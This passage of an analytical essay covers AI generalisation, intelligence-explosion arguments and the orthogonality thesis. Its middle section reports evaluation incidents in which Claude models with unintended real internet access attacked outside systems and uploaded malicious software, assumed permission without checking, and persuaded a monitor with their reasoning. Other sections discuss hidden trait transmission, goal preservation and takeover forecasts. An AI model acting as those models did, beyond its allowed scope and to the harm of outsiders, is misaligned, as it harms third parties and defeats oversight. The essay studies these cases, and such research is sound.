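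In the same study, the researchers had identified a pattern of internal activity associated with honesty before the harmful training. Strengthening this pattern in the misaligned model raised its score on an honesty test from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, higher than before the training. The model had evidently kept its representation of honesty but stopped acting on it. This seems to support both Millidge's claim that language models acquire human concepts robustly and Soares's claim that this doesn't determine what they will do.

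Developers also cannot always spot the cause by reading the training data. *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data* describes an experiment in which a misaligned model wrote sequences of numbers, and the researchers removed numbers with sinister associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned.

Good behaviour can also carry over to new situations. In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI replaced 5% of a model's usual reinforcement learning data with conversations that rewarded traits such as truthfulness, fairness and openness to correction. The model did better on 44 of 53 separate evaluations than a model given the same amount of ordinary training, and its average score across all 53 was 9.1 percentage points higher.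 Thirty of the improvements were statistically significant, as were three of the declines. In a stricter version of the experiment, all the added conversations were about health, but the model also improved on 17 evaluations unrelated to health, including tests of deception and of cheating at coding tasks. A model with the broader training was also better than the comparison model at resisting later attempts to make it misaligned.

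These are the best results so far for the view that values generalise. They rule out the idea that a model learns good behaviour only case by case. But the evaluations, however varied, covered problems that somebody had thought to test for, while Soares worries about situations that nobody has anticipated. The results also leave open whether a more intelligent system would reconsider its goals in those situations.

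### When the simulation was real

A similar situation arose by accident. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. In each test, the model's task was to break into a fictional target and retrieve a piece of secret information. Its instructions said that it had no internet access, but a configuration error had left it connected.

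Anthropic first reported three of the cases in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026). At the time, it regarded them as closer to operational failures because the models kept describing the internet as a simulation. By September, it had concluded that the models had been reckless and that their reasoning was biased.

In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public repository, and 15 outside systems installed it. Anthropic later showed each piece of evidence from the incident separately to other copies of the model, which judged 79% of the pieces to be signs of a real system. During the incident, the model had clearly judged the system to be real in about 1% of its actions.

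Mythos 5 could therefore recognise the evidence, so a lack of ability doesn't explain the mistake. The mistaken belief doesn't fully explain the behaviour either. The researchers reran the moment before the model committed to the upload, adding stronger signs that the internet was real. The share of runs in which it said the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the share in which it went ahead stayed at around 45%. Only telling it outright that the system was live on the public internet stopped it from uploading the software by that route, and even then it looked for a simulated way to do so in 22% of runs.

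Anthropic found no sign that the models had any goal beyond completing the exercise, and the models didn't try to hide what they did. But "solve the exercise" and "solve the exercise without harming outsiders" lead to the same behaviour in a sealed simulation, where there are no outsiders. The open connection made the two goals lead to different behaviour, much as moving the coin did for the two possible goals in CoinRun. The parallel is incomplete, because Mythos 5 mostly stopped once it had no room for doubt that the harm would be real. It seems to have had some aversion to causing real harm, but too little to make it stop when harm was only possible. Anthropic looked for a root cause in the training and found no single one.

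The models' judgement failed more clearly. A reminder to stay within the scope of the task stopped Mythos 5 in 90% of reruns when it came immediately before the next action, but in only 40% when the model had taken three turns since the reminder. Its own recent actions seem to have kept it going. Claude Opus 4.7 correctly recognised that its target was a real company but assumed, without checking, that it had permission to attack. It went ahead much less often when the researchers added hints that it didn't have permission.

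In one sense, the models handled novelty very well. Mythos 5 took almost 1,900 actions and got around one unforeseen obstacle after another, but it failed to recognise that its situation was no longer the one its instructions described. The ARC-AGI-3 games can't test for this failure, because nothing a player does in them can hurt anyone. The situation was also new to Anthropic, which had never tried an exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no intended solution within its scope. On this evidence, the models mainly failed in judgement, and their weak concern for possible harm made that failure dangerous.

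The incident also shows a gap in the argument that false beliefs get corrected and wrong goals don't. A false belief is tested only when it interferes with what the system is trying to do. Mythos 5 noted several times that its next step would work whether the internet was real or simulated. Its false belief never made an action fail, so hours of contact with the real world didn't correct it.

In a simulated version of the test, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 still did so about 30% of the time. These figures are hard to interpret because the newer models' outputs described their surroundings as simulated, which this time was correct. Isolating the tests from the internet would have prevented the four incidents, but it wouldn't solve the underlying problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026)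 mentions a separate case in which the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access, and the model took unauthorised actions there too.

### Stopping to ask

Plaut assumes that developers can't cover every situation in training or supervise every action afterwards, and therefore proposes that systems learn to notice when a situation is unfamiliar and then act cautiously. A system could do nothing, fall back on a safe routine or ask for help, as the coffee robot would about the vase.

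Recognizing that a situation is unfamiliar is the harder part. Plaut and colleagues tested this in CoinRun and found that sophisticated detection methods worked badly. A level with the coin in the middle looks much like any other level. The crude rule of asking for help after spending a long time on a level without solving it worked better. That rule would do little to prevent harm that happens early, such as a robot breaking a vase in its first minute.

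A system may also notice signs that it is acting in the real world and carry on regardless. Mythos 5 remarked of a website's defences, "smells like the REAL internet", but one step later it was fairly confident that it was in a simulation. Supervision by a second AI system doesn't necessarily help; one of Anthropic's monitors read the model's reasoning and was persuaded by it. A system also needs some way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after trying and failing to abandon the task.

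Plaut and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that can consult a mentor will eventually perform about as well as the mentor while asking for help less and less often. Because the agent is only guaranteed to do about as well as its mentor, the result offers little protection in research that is new to everyone, including the mentor. In a more practical experiment, the researchers told language-model agents that they could quit, and should quit if they couldn't rule out harmful consequences. On scales from 0 to 3, safety rose by 0.4 and helpfulness fell by 0.03.

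Answering an agent's questions would take more time in work where unfamiliar situations are common. Suppose an agent makes 1,000 decisions a day, and a person needs three minutes to answer each question. If the agent asks about 1% of its decisions, the answers take half an hour, and one person could look after 16 such agents in an eight-hour day. If it asks about 20%, the answers take ten hours, so one person could not keep up with even a single agent. Scientific research is probably nearer the second case, and it is also where people most want systems that can handle novelty. Answering would take less time if the agent asked only when a mistake could do serious or permanent harm. It could then explore an unfamiliar game freely but would have to ask before publishing software that strangers might install. To apply that rule, however, it would have to recognise that real people might install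 the software.

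## Do these definitions support the idea of an intelligence explosion?

An AI system that can do original research could also do research on AI, and so help build a system better than itself. The statistician I. J. Good based an argument on this possibility in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so this machine could design better machines than people can, and those could design better ones still. Good concluded that there would "unquestionably" be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control.

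None of the definitions by Legg and Hutter, Chollet and others implies that an intelligence explosion will happen. Whether one happens depends on how much each improvement in AI speeds up the next, and the most detailed evidence on that dates from November 2026.

### One quantity or many abilities

Good's first step is sound, because a machine that beats people at every intellectual task also beats them at designing machines. But each later machine must be better at designing machines than the one before it, or the chain stops. The first machine might produce a successor that is far better at medicine and translation but no better at AI research. Good's argument therefore needs a premise that the paper's famous passage leaves out, which is that intelligence is a single quantity and that a system can use its intelligence to increase it.

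Designing an AI system takes several abilities, including choosing a question, thinking of a method, writing the code, running the experiments and judging the results. If a successor writes code ten times as fast but chooses questions no better, it may only test mediocre ideas more quickly. Language models' scores on different tests are correlated, which is some evidence that abilities tend to improve together, but it doesn't show that a machine that improved one of its abilities would improve the rest.

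The argument for an intelligence explosion would still work as long as the abilities needed for AI research improved together, even if a system's other abilities did not improve.

### Chollet's essay and Yudkowsky's reply

Chollet disputed Good's argument in *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*, two years before he published his measure of intelligence. Yudkowsky answered the essay passage by passage in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017).

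Chollet thinks that intelligence depends on a body, an environment and a culture, and that believers in an intelligence explosion instead picture it as a "brain in jar" that someone could improve without changing anything around it. He doubts that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days, because it is built for a body with hands, a mouth and eyes on a moving head. Children who grow up outside human culture don't develop normal human intelligence. On this view, improving only the brain would do little for intelligence, just as speeding up only the conveyor belt would do little for a factory's output.

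Yudkowsky replies that people have learned to drive cars and fly aeroplanes, which evolution never prepared them for, and could probably learn to operate an octopus-like robot. If an AI system took three days to learn to use such a body, the delay would hardly matter. Chollet's examples show that a learner needs some experience of its surroundings, but not that it needs a lot. The children are weak evidence because human infants have almost always had other people around them, so evolution had no reason to produce a mind that could develop alone. These are good replies to the claim that an explosion is impossible, but they don't settle how much experience AI research requires. Some of that experience comes slowly, because a large training run can take weeks however fast the researcher thinks.

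Chollet also cites the no-free-lunch theorem as proof that there is no general intelligence. Yudkowsky's answer, on which much of his reply rests, is that the theorem averages over all possible worlds, while an AI system only has to work in this one, which is highly ordered. He illustrates this with rules for predicting coin tosses. One rule always gives heads a probability of 0.73, which is ideal for a single kind of biased coin. Laplace's rule of succession instead gives heads a probability of

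(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

after M heads and N tails. It starts at one half, rises to 5/6 after four heads in a row, and gets close to the right figure for any coin within a few hundred tosses. But if the sequence keeps repeating heads, tails, tails, Laplace's rule just settles on a probability of one third for heads, whereas a person soon spots the pattern. Solomonoff's method, which no computer can carry out, would learn any pattern that a short program could generate.

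Each of these predictors can use more of the regularities in the real world than the one before it, and none does much worse than guessing if the coin is fair. Yudkowsky thinks people are more general than octopuses in the same sense. People have walked on the Moon, where there is no air but past experience is still a guide to the future.

Yudkowsky is right about the theorem, and Chollet's later work is closer to Yudkowsky's position than the essay was, because its scale of generalisation, which places people at "extreme generalisation", assumes that some minds are more general than others. The coin example shows that predictors differ in generality, but it doesn't show that one predictor could invent a more general one, since someone could apply Laplace's rule to coins indefinitely without discovering Solomonoff's method.

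Chollet also argues that the most brilliant people don't take over the world, and that no person could build an advanced AI system alone. Civilisation builds such systems, using its books, computers and accumulated knowledge, so he expects that no single AI system will design one greater than itself. Yudkowsky objects that differences between people are a poor guide to what other kinds of mind could do. The failure of even the cleverest chimpanzees to build a rocket didn't show that humans couldn't build one. He also mentions a chess match in which Kasparov beat thousands of people who coordinated their moves online, which suggests that combining many minds is an inefficient way to think.

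His best example is AlphaGo Zero. Without studying any human games, this program played Go against itself for three days and surpassed everything people had learned about the game. This disproves the general rule that a single system can't outdo a whole civilisation. Go is a very favourable case, though, because the program could play any number of games inside a computer, and the rules always determined who had won. AI research resembles Go when an automatic test can score a new model, but not when a researcher has to decide what is worth testing.

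The history of science is Chollet's strongest evidence. Researchers now need longer training and work in narrower fields, yet by his account physics advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as in the fifty years before. If science has needed more and more effort to keep up a steady pace, AI research may too. Yudkowsky broadly accepts that recent progress has been no faster, but he blames human bureaucracy and the need to teach each new person from the beginning. A machine, he argues, could avoid that teaching by copying what it knew. He also disputes Chollet's claim that no complex system in the real world grows exponentially, noting that the world economy has done so for a long time.

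The economy is a good counterexample to that claim. But it grew partly because the number of people doing the work kept rising, so we can't infer that better ideas alone would have kept it growing. Copying a machine would avoid having to educate each new one, but it wouldn't make further discoveries easier once the easy ones had been made.

### When feedback accelerates

Yudkowsky, in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, identifies the main issue as the returns on "cognitive reinvestment", or how much ability a system gains by using its present ability to improve itself. A simple equation shows why so much depends on this. Suppose that each doubling of AI's ability makes AI research s times as fast, and that the next doubling takes d times as much research as the last. If Tₙ is the time taken by the nth doubling, then

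Tₙ₊₁ = Tₙ / r, where r = s / d.

Suppose the first doubling takes 12 months. If research then becomes 1.5 times as fast and the next doubling takes 1.2 times as much research, r is 1.25 and the second doubling takes 9.6 months. If the two figures are swapped, r is 0.8 and the second doubling takes 15 months.

| Return, r | Second doubling | Third doubling | First ten doublings together |
|---|---|---|---|
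| 0.8 | 15 months | 18.8 months | About 33 years |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 10 years |
| 1.25 | 9.6 months | 7.7 months | About 4.5 years |

When r is below 1, progress keeps slowing down but never stops. When r stays at 1.25, the equation gives infinitely many doublings within five years, which is physically impossible, so r would have to fall at some point. Yudkowsky accepts physical limits, but compares an explosion to a supernova, whose heat is finite but would still kill anyone nearby.

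Good in effect assumed that r would be above 1, and Chollet thinks it will be below 1. The equation leaves out growth in the number of researchers and computers, which can keep progress steady even when r is low, as may have happened in science. The return could also change, for example if AI systems ran out of computing power for their experiments.

### What would have to grow

The meaning of "doubling" intelligence is unclear because the definitions measure different things. Legg and Hutter's scores stop at 1, so a system that scored 0.6 could never double its score. AIXI has the highest possible score, but no computer can run it or calculate the scores, so nobody knows how far below it people are. The measure also doesn't account for thinking time, so research could speed up greatly with little change in the score. For example, a copy of a human researcher that made the same choices a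 thousand times as fast could do a year's thinking in about nine hours, but it would get the same score.

On Chollet's measure, a system becomes more intelligent only by learning more efficiently. If an AI system wrote a million practice problems for its successor, the successor might become much more skilled without becoming any more intelligent. Extra computing would help only if the system used it to learn more from each example. An intelligence explosion in Chollet's sense would require a series of discoveries about how to learn, each of which made the next one easier to find. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that efficiency has risen, at least in games, but benchmark scores in general can rise either because systems learn more efficiently or because they get more practice and computing.

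Performance definitions set the lowest requirement for an intelligence explosion to begin. The feedback can start once AI systems can do all the work of AI research, whether they learn as a child does or recombine techniques they have read about. Sustaining the feedback is harder. A system with a large store of known techniques might greatly improve its successor by applying them all, but if neither system could come up with new ones, the improvement would end there. Each generation of AI brings research problems that are new to everyone, so even under a performance definition, r depends partly on how well the systems handle novelty.

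### The pace at Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, spent 11 weeks in 2026 examining whether AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. It reviewed internal data on models, computing and staffing, and interviewed about 15 employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimates that the company's models have improved about twice as fast on well-specified tasks since October 2025 as they did before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the change, and tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.

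The figure of two is uncertain. Lorica reports that it ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and drops to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, observes that one could still argue from released models alone that there was a single jump and no lasting change of pace. The case for a lasting change relies on the company's internal models. Anthropic also redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check much of the reasoning.

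If the estimate is about right, AI must be increasing the amount of research work by much more than a factor of two. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Models improve both because companies use more computing to train them and because researchers find better methods. If each normally contributes half, and computing grows no faster than before, better methods have to arrive three times as fast to double the overall pace. Cotra allows for a range of two to three.
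2. Finding better methods takes both labour and computing for experiments. If these matter equally, progress on methods rises with the square root of labour, so two to three times the progress takes four to nine times the labour.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner, so by now the increase in labour may need to be about tenfold.

Anthropic's staff informally estimated their own speed-up at about twelvefold, close to Cotra's result. This agreement is not very strong evidence, since people often misjudge how much a tool helps them.

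Chollet's essay claimed that human brains "were never a significant bottleneck in the AI-design process". Yudkowsky disagreed, and guessed that if AI researchers could think a thousand times as fast, progress might be 50 times as fast. For the same speedup, Cotra's square-root rule implies that progress on methods would be about 32 times as fast, before allowing for ideas becoming harder to find. If AI has really doubled the pace of progress at Anthropic without faster growth in computing, a shortage of research labour was holding progress back, and Chollet was wrong on this point.

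Chollet's argument that progress takes growing effort is stronger. Cotra estimates that about ten times as much labour has only doubled the pace of progress. But the estimate assumes diminishing returns, so it can't also be used to prove them.

### Is the return above one?

We can't infer the value of r from a doubling in the pace of progress, because the pace could stay at that level for years if harder problems cancelled out each further improvement in AI. The value of r is above 1 only if AI's own improvements keep raising the pace even when computing power doesn't grow.

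Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, breaks the feedback into three stages. More capable models supply more research labour, more labour increases total research effort, and more effort produces more capable models. In the equation, the first two stages determine s and the third determines d.

Tom Davidson thinks METR's evidence greatly strengthens the case for the first stage. Anthropic's models provided a great deal of extra labour after an improvement that would earlier have taken about two years. The case for the second stage has changed less. The new evidence counts against the extreme view that labour hardly helps unless computing grows faster too, but computing could still cap the speed-up at several times today's pace. Some better methods may also work only in larger models, and researchers couldn't discover those without larger training runs. METR saw no sign of a serious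 bottleneck in the next 12 months, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of several possible ones. Davidson thinks the case for the last stage is slightly stronger, because part of the faster progress in late 2025 probably came from something other than AI's help.

Davidson concludes that an explosion has become more likely but that "it could still go either way". This seems fair, because METR's assessment is good evidence that AI can speed up AI research, the first step in Good's argument, but much weaker evidence that the process will keep accelerating by itself.

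### Uneven research skills

OpenAI's figures are more relevant to the hidden premise that intelligence is one quantity. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's agents completed, without help, 46% of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that success varied greatly with the type of work. The agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but only 25% of those that involved writing complex code for the software that runs a finished model for its users.

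The agents are therefore useful researchers but not yet better than people at everything, as Good's machine would be. The gap between 79% and 25% shows that AI research doesn't draw on one uniform ability. People can still do what the agents can't, so the feedback can continue, but the agents' weakest abilities limit how far the pace can rise until they catch up. The doubling from 23% to 46% in seven months suggests that this may happen soon, though people chose which tasks to hand over and may have chosen differently as the agents improved.

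Judgement is harder to measure. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, updated METR's tests with longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of these tasks. In one, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff considered none of them useful. In the other, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

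Developers can train a model on millions of coding or mathematics problems because a computer can check the answers, but nobody can quickly check whether a new research direction was a good choice. If AI systems remain poor at such choices, people will have to keep making them, and Good's argument will not apply in full. But the results show only where models stood in November 2026, and AI systems can now produce several kinds of mathematical proof that they couldn't produce a year or two before that date.

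### Forecasts

Some forecasters expect an explosion very soon. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Paul Christiano predicts very rapid progress, sees a possible AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, and wants developers to pause until alignment and security are much better.

Others, such as the researcher Ege Erdil, expect a longer wait. A forecast of when AI will be able to do all human work is an estimate of when Good's starting point will arrive, not of what r will be afterwards. Someone could think full automation is a long way off and still expect an explosion soon after it, or expect automation soon but think progress will slow once the easier discoveries run out.

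## Do arguments for AI risk use "intelligence" in two senses?

The danger of an intelligence explosion depends largely on the goals of the resulting systems. A common argument for expecting danger combines two claims, that AI will become far more intelligent than people and that intelligence doesn't determine goals. The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object that both claims can be true only if "intelligence" means something different in each. Their objection works against the argument as they state it. Defenders can restate the argument using a single meaning, but it then shows only that dangerous goals are possible, not that they are likely.

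### Bostrom's orthogonality thesis

In *The Superintelligent Will* (2012), the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, meaning something an agent wants for its own sake and not as a step towards something else. He calls this the orthogonality thesis, because one could plot intelligence and goals on two axes at right angles and find a possible agent at nearly every point. On this view, a superintelligent machine might care only about counting the grains of sand on the island of Boracay.

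Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". He avoids the word "rationality" because some philosophers think that being rational includes having sensible aims. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pain unless it will fall on a Tuesday, so he would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild headache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference was irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that, but points out that the man could still be a brilliant planner, and so highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

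The thesis has exceptions. A very simple system may be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent system that urgently wanted to become less intelligent wouldn't stay intelligent for long. The thesis also covers only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. Bostrom separately claims that a machine with a simple goal would be easier to build than one with human values.

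### Where the word shifts

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstruct the standard argument roughly as follows:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would be unable to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Superintelligent AI therefore poses an existential risk, such as a risk of human extinction.

Step 1 uses "intelligence" in a general sense. It concerns a machine that far exceeds people in almost every kind of thinking, and people think about whether their goals are worth pursuing. Step 2 uses an instrumental sense, in which intelligence is the ability to find good ways of reaching a goal, whatever the goal is. Müller and Cannon accept both steps when they read them this way, but the conclusion no longer follows. Similarly, any level of manual dexterity can go with any amount of medical knowledge,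 but it doesn't follow that a surgeon might know no medicine, because being a surgeon takes more than dexterity.

| Sense in step 1 | Sense in step 2 | Müller and Cannon's verdict |
|---|---|---|
| General | Instrumental | Both steps are true, but the conclusion doesn't follow |
| General | General | Step 2 is doubtful, because such a system could examine its goals and change them |
| Instrumental | Instrumental | Such a system may be possible, but it is unclear how it would become an existential risk |

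Chess programs are already superhuman, but they are harmless because they consider only the board. A dangerous one would have to realise that it needs electricity, or that it could win by bribing its opponent. Müller and Cannon call this moving to a wider frame. They compare a foot soldier, who finds good ways to carry out an order, with a commander, who has to keep working out which problem matters now and may give up a battle to win the war. They ask why a machine that can widen its frame far enough to threaten humanity would not also consider whether winning at chess matters.

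### What the definitions imply

Legg and Hutter's definition is instrumental, because the environment sets the reward. AIXI, the agent that scores highest under this definition, does not evaluate whether the reward is worth having. It would learn to write excellent essays on ethics or to be cruel, depending on which the environment rewarded. But AIXI is not limited to a single task such as chess, so an agent can, at least in theory, combine enormous breadth with a fixed goal.

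Critics made this point in *Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid*, an online debate that Cannon started. One participant answered that AIXI can't reason about its goals at all, so it doesn't show that a system able to reason about its goals would keep them. That is correct, but AIXI still shows that a system can be extremely capable without questioning its goals. AIXI is physically impossible, but Armstrong argues in *General Purpose Intelligence* that physically possible agents could also combine superintelligence with essentially arbitrary goals.

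Chollet's measure leaves the value of each task to the examiner, so it doesn't assess which goals are worth pursuing. If the examiner values forging signatures as highly as setting broken bones, learning either counts equally toward a system's score. An examiner could add moral judgement to the tasks and score it against a panel's verdicts. A good score would show that the system had learned to predict those verdicts, but not that it would act on them.

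Some other definitions include reflection. *The Start Button Problem* (2025) quotes one by Roli and colleagues that requires a truly general AI to "identify and refine its goals autonomously". This definition fits Müller and Cannon's general sense well. But a machine could outdo people at engineering, persuasion and war without questioning its orders, and refusing to call it "truly general" would not make it safer. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) instead uses "intelligence" for pursuing a goal well and "wisdom" for asking whether the goal deserves to be pursued.

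### When a rule stops making sense

Suppose a library puts a robot in charge of its rare books and tells it never to let one leave the building. One night a pipe bursts and floods the reading room. Whoever wrote the rule hadn't considered this possibility. A robot that handles novelty well should see that the rule was meant to protect the books, and carry them to the café across the road.

The robot has changed what it is trying to do, but only by going back from the rule to the rule's purpose. Instrumental reasoning is enough to explain this change if the robot's goal was always to protect the books. But if its final goal really is to keep the books indoors, more instrumental skill will only make it better at that, and it may lock the door against the firefighters even if it fully understands what the librarians wanted.

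Müller and Cannon give the example of an adult who lets a young child win at chess. The adult seems to revise the goal of the game, but probably wanted the child to enjoy the afternoon all along. A critic in the online debate pointed out that another parent might decide the child needs to learn that the world is hard, and play to win. Both parents have considered more than the game itself, but they still disagree about what goal to pursue.

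Some tests of novelty, such as the ARC-AGI-3 games, require a system to discover its goal. Legg and Hutter note a similar complication in tests that use rewards, which mix learning what the task is with solving it. But in both cases someone else has set the goal, and the system only has to discover it.

The instrumental view is harder to defend when a machine's goal doesn't cover the new situation. If a machine's final goal is to protect people, and somebody invents a way to copy a human mind onto a computer, the machine has to decide whether the copies are people. It may know every physical fact about them and still not have an answer. Skill at planning won't supply one, because the machine must first settle what it is planning for. Coping with novelty here requires something like reflection on ends, which supports Müller and Cannon's view that the two are connected. But the machine might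 still extend its goal in a way people wouldn't accept.

### Is instrumental ability enough?

The mathematician Olle Häggström gives the most direct reply in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both steps need only instrumental intelligence. He can't think of any part of intelligence that wouldn't serve some goal. Widening the frame helps in reaching goals, because a machine whose goal is to win at Go has a reason to consider whether it might be switched off.

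Müller and Cannon list thoughts that such a machine is supposed to have, such as robbing a bank to pay a bribe, and others that it apparently can't have, such as that keeping a promise is better than breaking it. They find the line between the two groups arbitrary. Häggström replies that the machine can consider all of these thoughts, just as an intelligent person can consider whether the moon is made of green cheese, and then reject the false ones. If "better" means "leading to more wins at Go", keeping a promise is not in itself better.

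This answers the charge of arbitrariness, because a thought matters to the machine only if it bears on winning. But it assumes that "better" has no meaning independent of the machine's goal, which Häggström accepts is open to dispute. Müller and Cannon accept that highly capable instrumental AI could do very serious, perhaps catastrophic, damage. They deny that it would be a general superintelligence, so part of the disagreement is about what to call the danger.

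### Able to reflect but not moved

People reflect on their goals, revise them and act on the result, so Müller and Cannon think anyone who says a superintelligence wouldn't do the same should give an argument. Häggström gives one, using the example of a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. If the machine considers protecting ecosystems instead, it needs a standard for comparing the two goals, and its only standard is the number of paperclips. Changing its goal would usually mean fewer paperclips, so it keeps the one it has.

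A machine whose goal is to make paperclips would sometimes change that goal for the sake of paperclips. For example, a stronger machine might threaten to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the first machine adopts a new goal, and promise to maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paperclips if it does. *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses cases like this to argue against a strong version of the thesis, which says that nearly every combination of intelligence and goal is possible in any environment. The cases don't rule out a weaker version, which says that nearly every combination is possible in some environment.

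Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to keep its goals, because an agent that drops a goal doesn't fail at anything it still wants. In the online debate about the paper, a critic adapts one of their examples. Marian wants to paint a wall blue, which takes two days, and she knows she will lose this goal overnight unless she presses a button. She doesn't press it, and the next day she leaves the wall unfinished without regret. The critic says she was irrational when she decided not to press the button, because she still wanted a blue wall and chose to prevent it.

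The critic seems right if Marian's goal is that the wall end up blue. If she only wants to act on whatever goal she has at the time, she has made no mistake. In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to show that rational agents have a bias towards preserving their desires, even if those desires are picked at random. A bias allows exceptions, and a real system might also lose its goal through a fault or further training.

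Dung (2024), in *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?*, adds that knowing what is right is different from wanting to do it. A superintelligence might write the best ethics papers and not care about their conclusions. A modest example of this difference is the misaligned language model that still represented honesty but didn't act on it. Dung also notes that developers can train the same kind of system to pursue almost any reward. Some game-playing systems have learned to circle endlessly to collect points instead of playing the game as intended.

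The opposing case is that ability and values develop together. Dung quotes the philosopher Peter Railton's suggestion that learning to notice what matters morally and learning to notice other features of the world may depend on each other. If so, developers couldn't easily remove one without damaging the other. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that evolved intelligence is full of values, because what an organism learns depends on what it needs. This is a good reason to expect any learner to have some values, but learners can have very different values, as wasps and nurses do. Dung accepts that it is an open question whether only some rewards can produce the wide range of abilities a superintelligence would have.

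Human beings are a difficult case for Dung's side. He suggests that our real final goals may be basic drives, such as those for food and oxygen, which reflection doesn't change. But Bostrom mentions people who decide to have a child expecting that they will come to value the child for its own sake. These people seem to knowingly adopt a new final goal, although they may do so because they already want to become someone who values a child in that way.

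### Where reflection might lead

Even a machine that did revise its goals might not become kinder. Häggström lists three conditions that would make moral improvement reliable: there are objective moral truths, a sufficiently intelligent agent can learn them, and anyone who learns them will act on them. In a 2020 survey cited by Dung, about 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards the view that there are such truths, and about 41% towards the view that moral judgements motivate whoever makes them. If the two opinions were independent, about 27% would hold both. The real share is probably lower because, according to Dung, believing in moral truths makes people more likely to reject the second view.

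The second view may not help much anyway. Its supporters can say that someone who calls killing wrong but feels no reluctance to kill isn't making a sincere moral judgement. On this view, a machine that called killing wrong while killing people would be insincere, but it would be just as dangerous.

A machine that followed the moral truth could also be bad for humanity. Häggström notes that if only pleasure mattered, the machine might replace people with matter arranged to produce the most pleasure. Müller and Cannon think there are some arguments that human extinction would be ethically best, but say that calling it a "risk" would miss the point if extinction were best. People who want humanity to survive would still have reason to call it a risk.

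Reflection might also lead different agents to different goals. One participant in the debate with Cannon imagined an American nationalist and a Chinese nationalist who both become far more intelligent without changing sides, because their loyalties come from their histories and not from errors in reasoning. Häggström considers a middle possibility, that reflection leads to one of a limited number of stable goals. Developers would then need to start a system with goals close enough to a good stable goal.

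There is some historical evidence that intelligence and moral judgement go together. Dung cites the computer scientist Scott Aaronson's observation that very few great twentieth-century scientists supported Nazi Germany, with Werner Heisenberg perhaps the most striking exception. But those scientists all had human instincts and upbringings, so their example is weak evidence about a mind that has neither.

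### The argument without the disputed word

Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis would happily drop the word "intelligence". Armstrong, in *Arguing orthogonality published form*, says that it has "too many connotations" and prefers "efficiency" or "instrumental rationality". The argument could then run:

1. People may build AI systems that are better than people at getting results in almost any circumstances, including unforeseen ones, and may be unable to control them.
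2. Being good at getting results doesn't guarantee goals that are compatible with human survival.
3. Such systems would therefore pose some risk to human survival.

This version relies on the same ability throughout, so Müller and Cannon's charge doesn't apply to it. Its second step is also easier to defend than the orthogonality thesis, because it requires only that some dangerous goals can be combined with great ability, not that almost all goals can. Someone who rejects this step has to show that the ability to get results comes with safe goals, and neither Railton's suggestion nor the history of science comes close to showing that.

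The drawback is that "some risk" could be very small. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* criticizes writers on AI risk for defending the modest claim that hostile AI is possible and then proceeding as if they had shown it to be likely. The criticism is fair wherever the orthogonality thesis is the only support for a high estimate of risk. Estimating the probability requires evidence about which goals training produces and how they carry over to new situations.

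Conflicting goals might not lead to disaster either. In *Defending Alignment*, Rory Svarc examines an argument by Cappelen and colleagues that refers to "extremely powerful" AI and doesn't depend on the word "intelligence". He points out that countries have conflicting goals too, and that a father needs some power to look after his children, but it doesn't follow that he should seek as much as possible. Svarc argues that to show catastrophe is likely, Cappelen and colleagues would have to show that, for a wide range of goals, seeking power is a system's best option all things considered, even when it destroys humanity. Whether it is the best option depends on what else the system wants and how well people can resist it, as well as on the system's ability.
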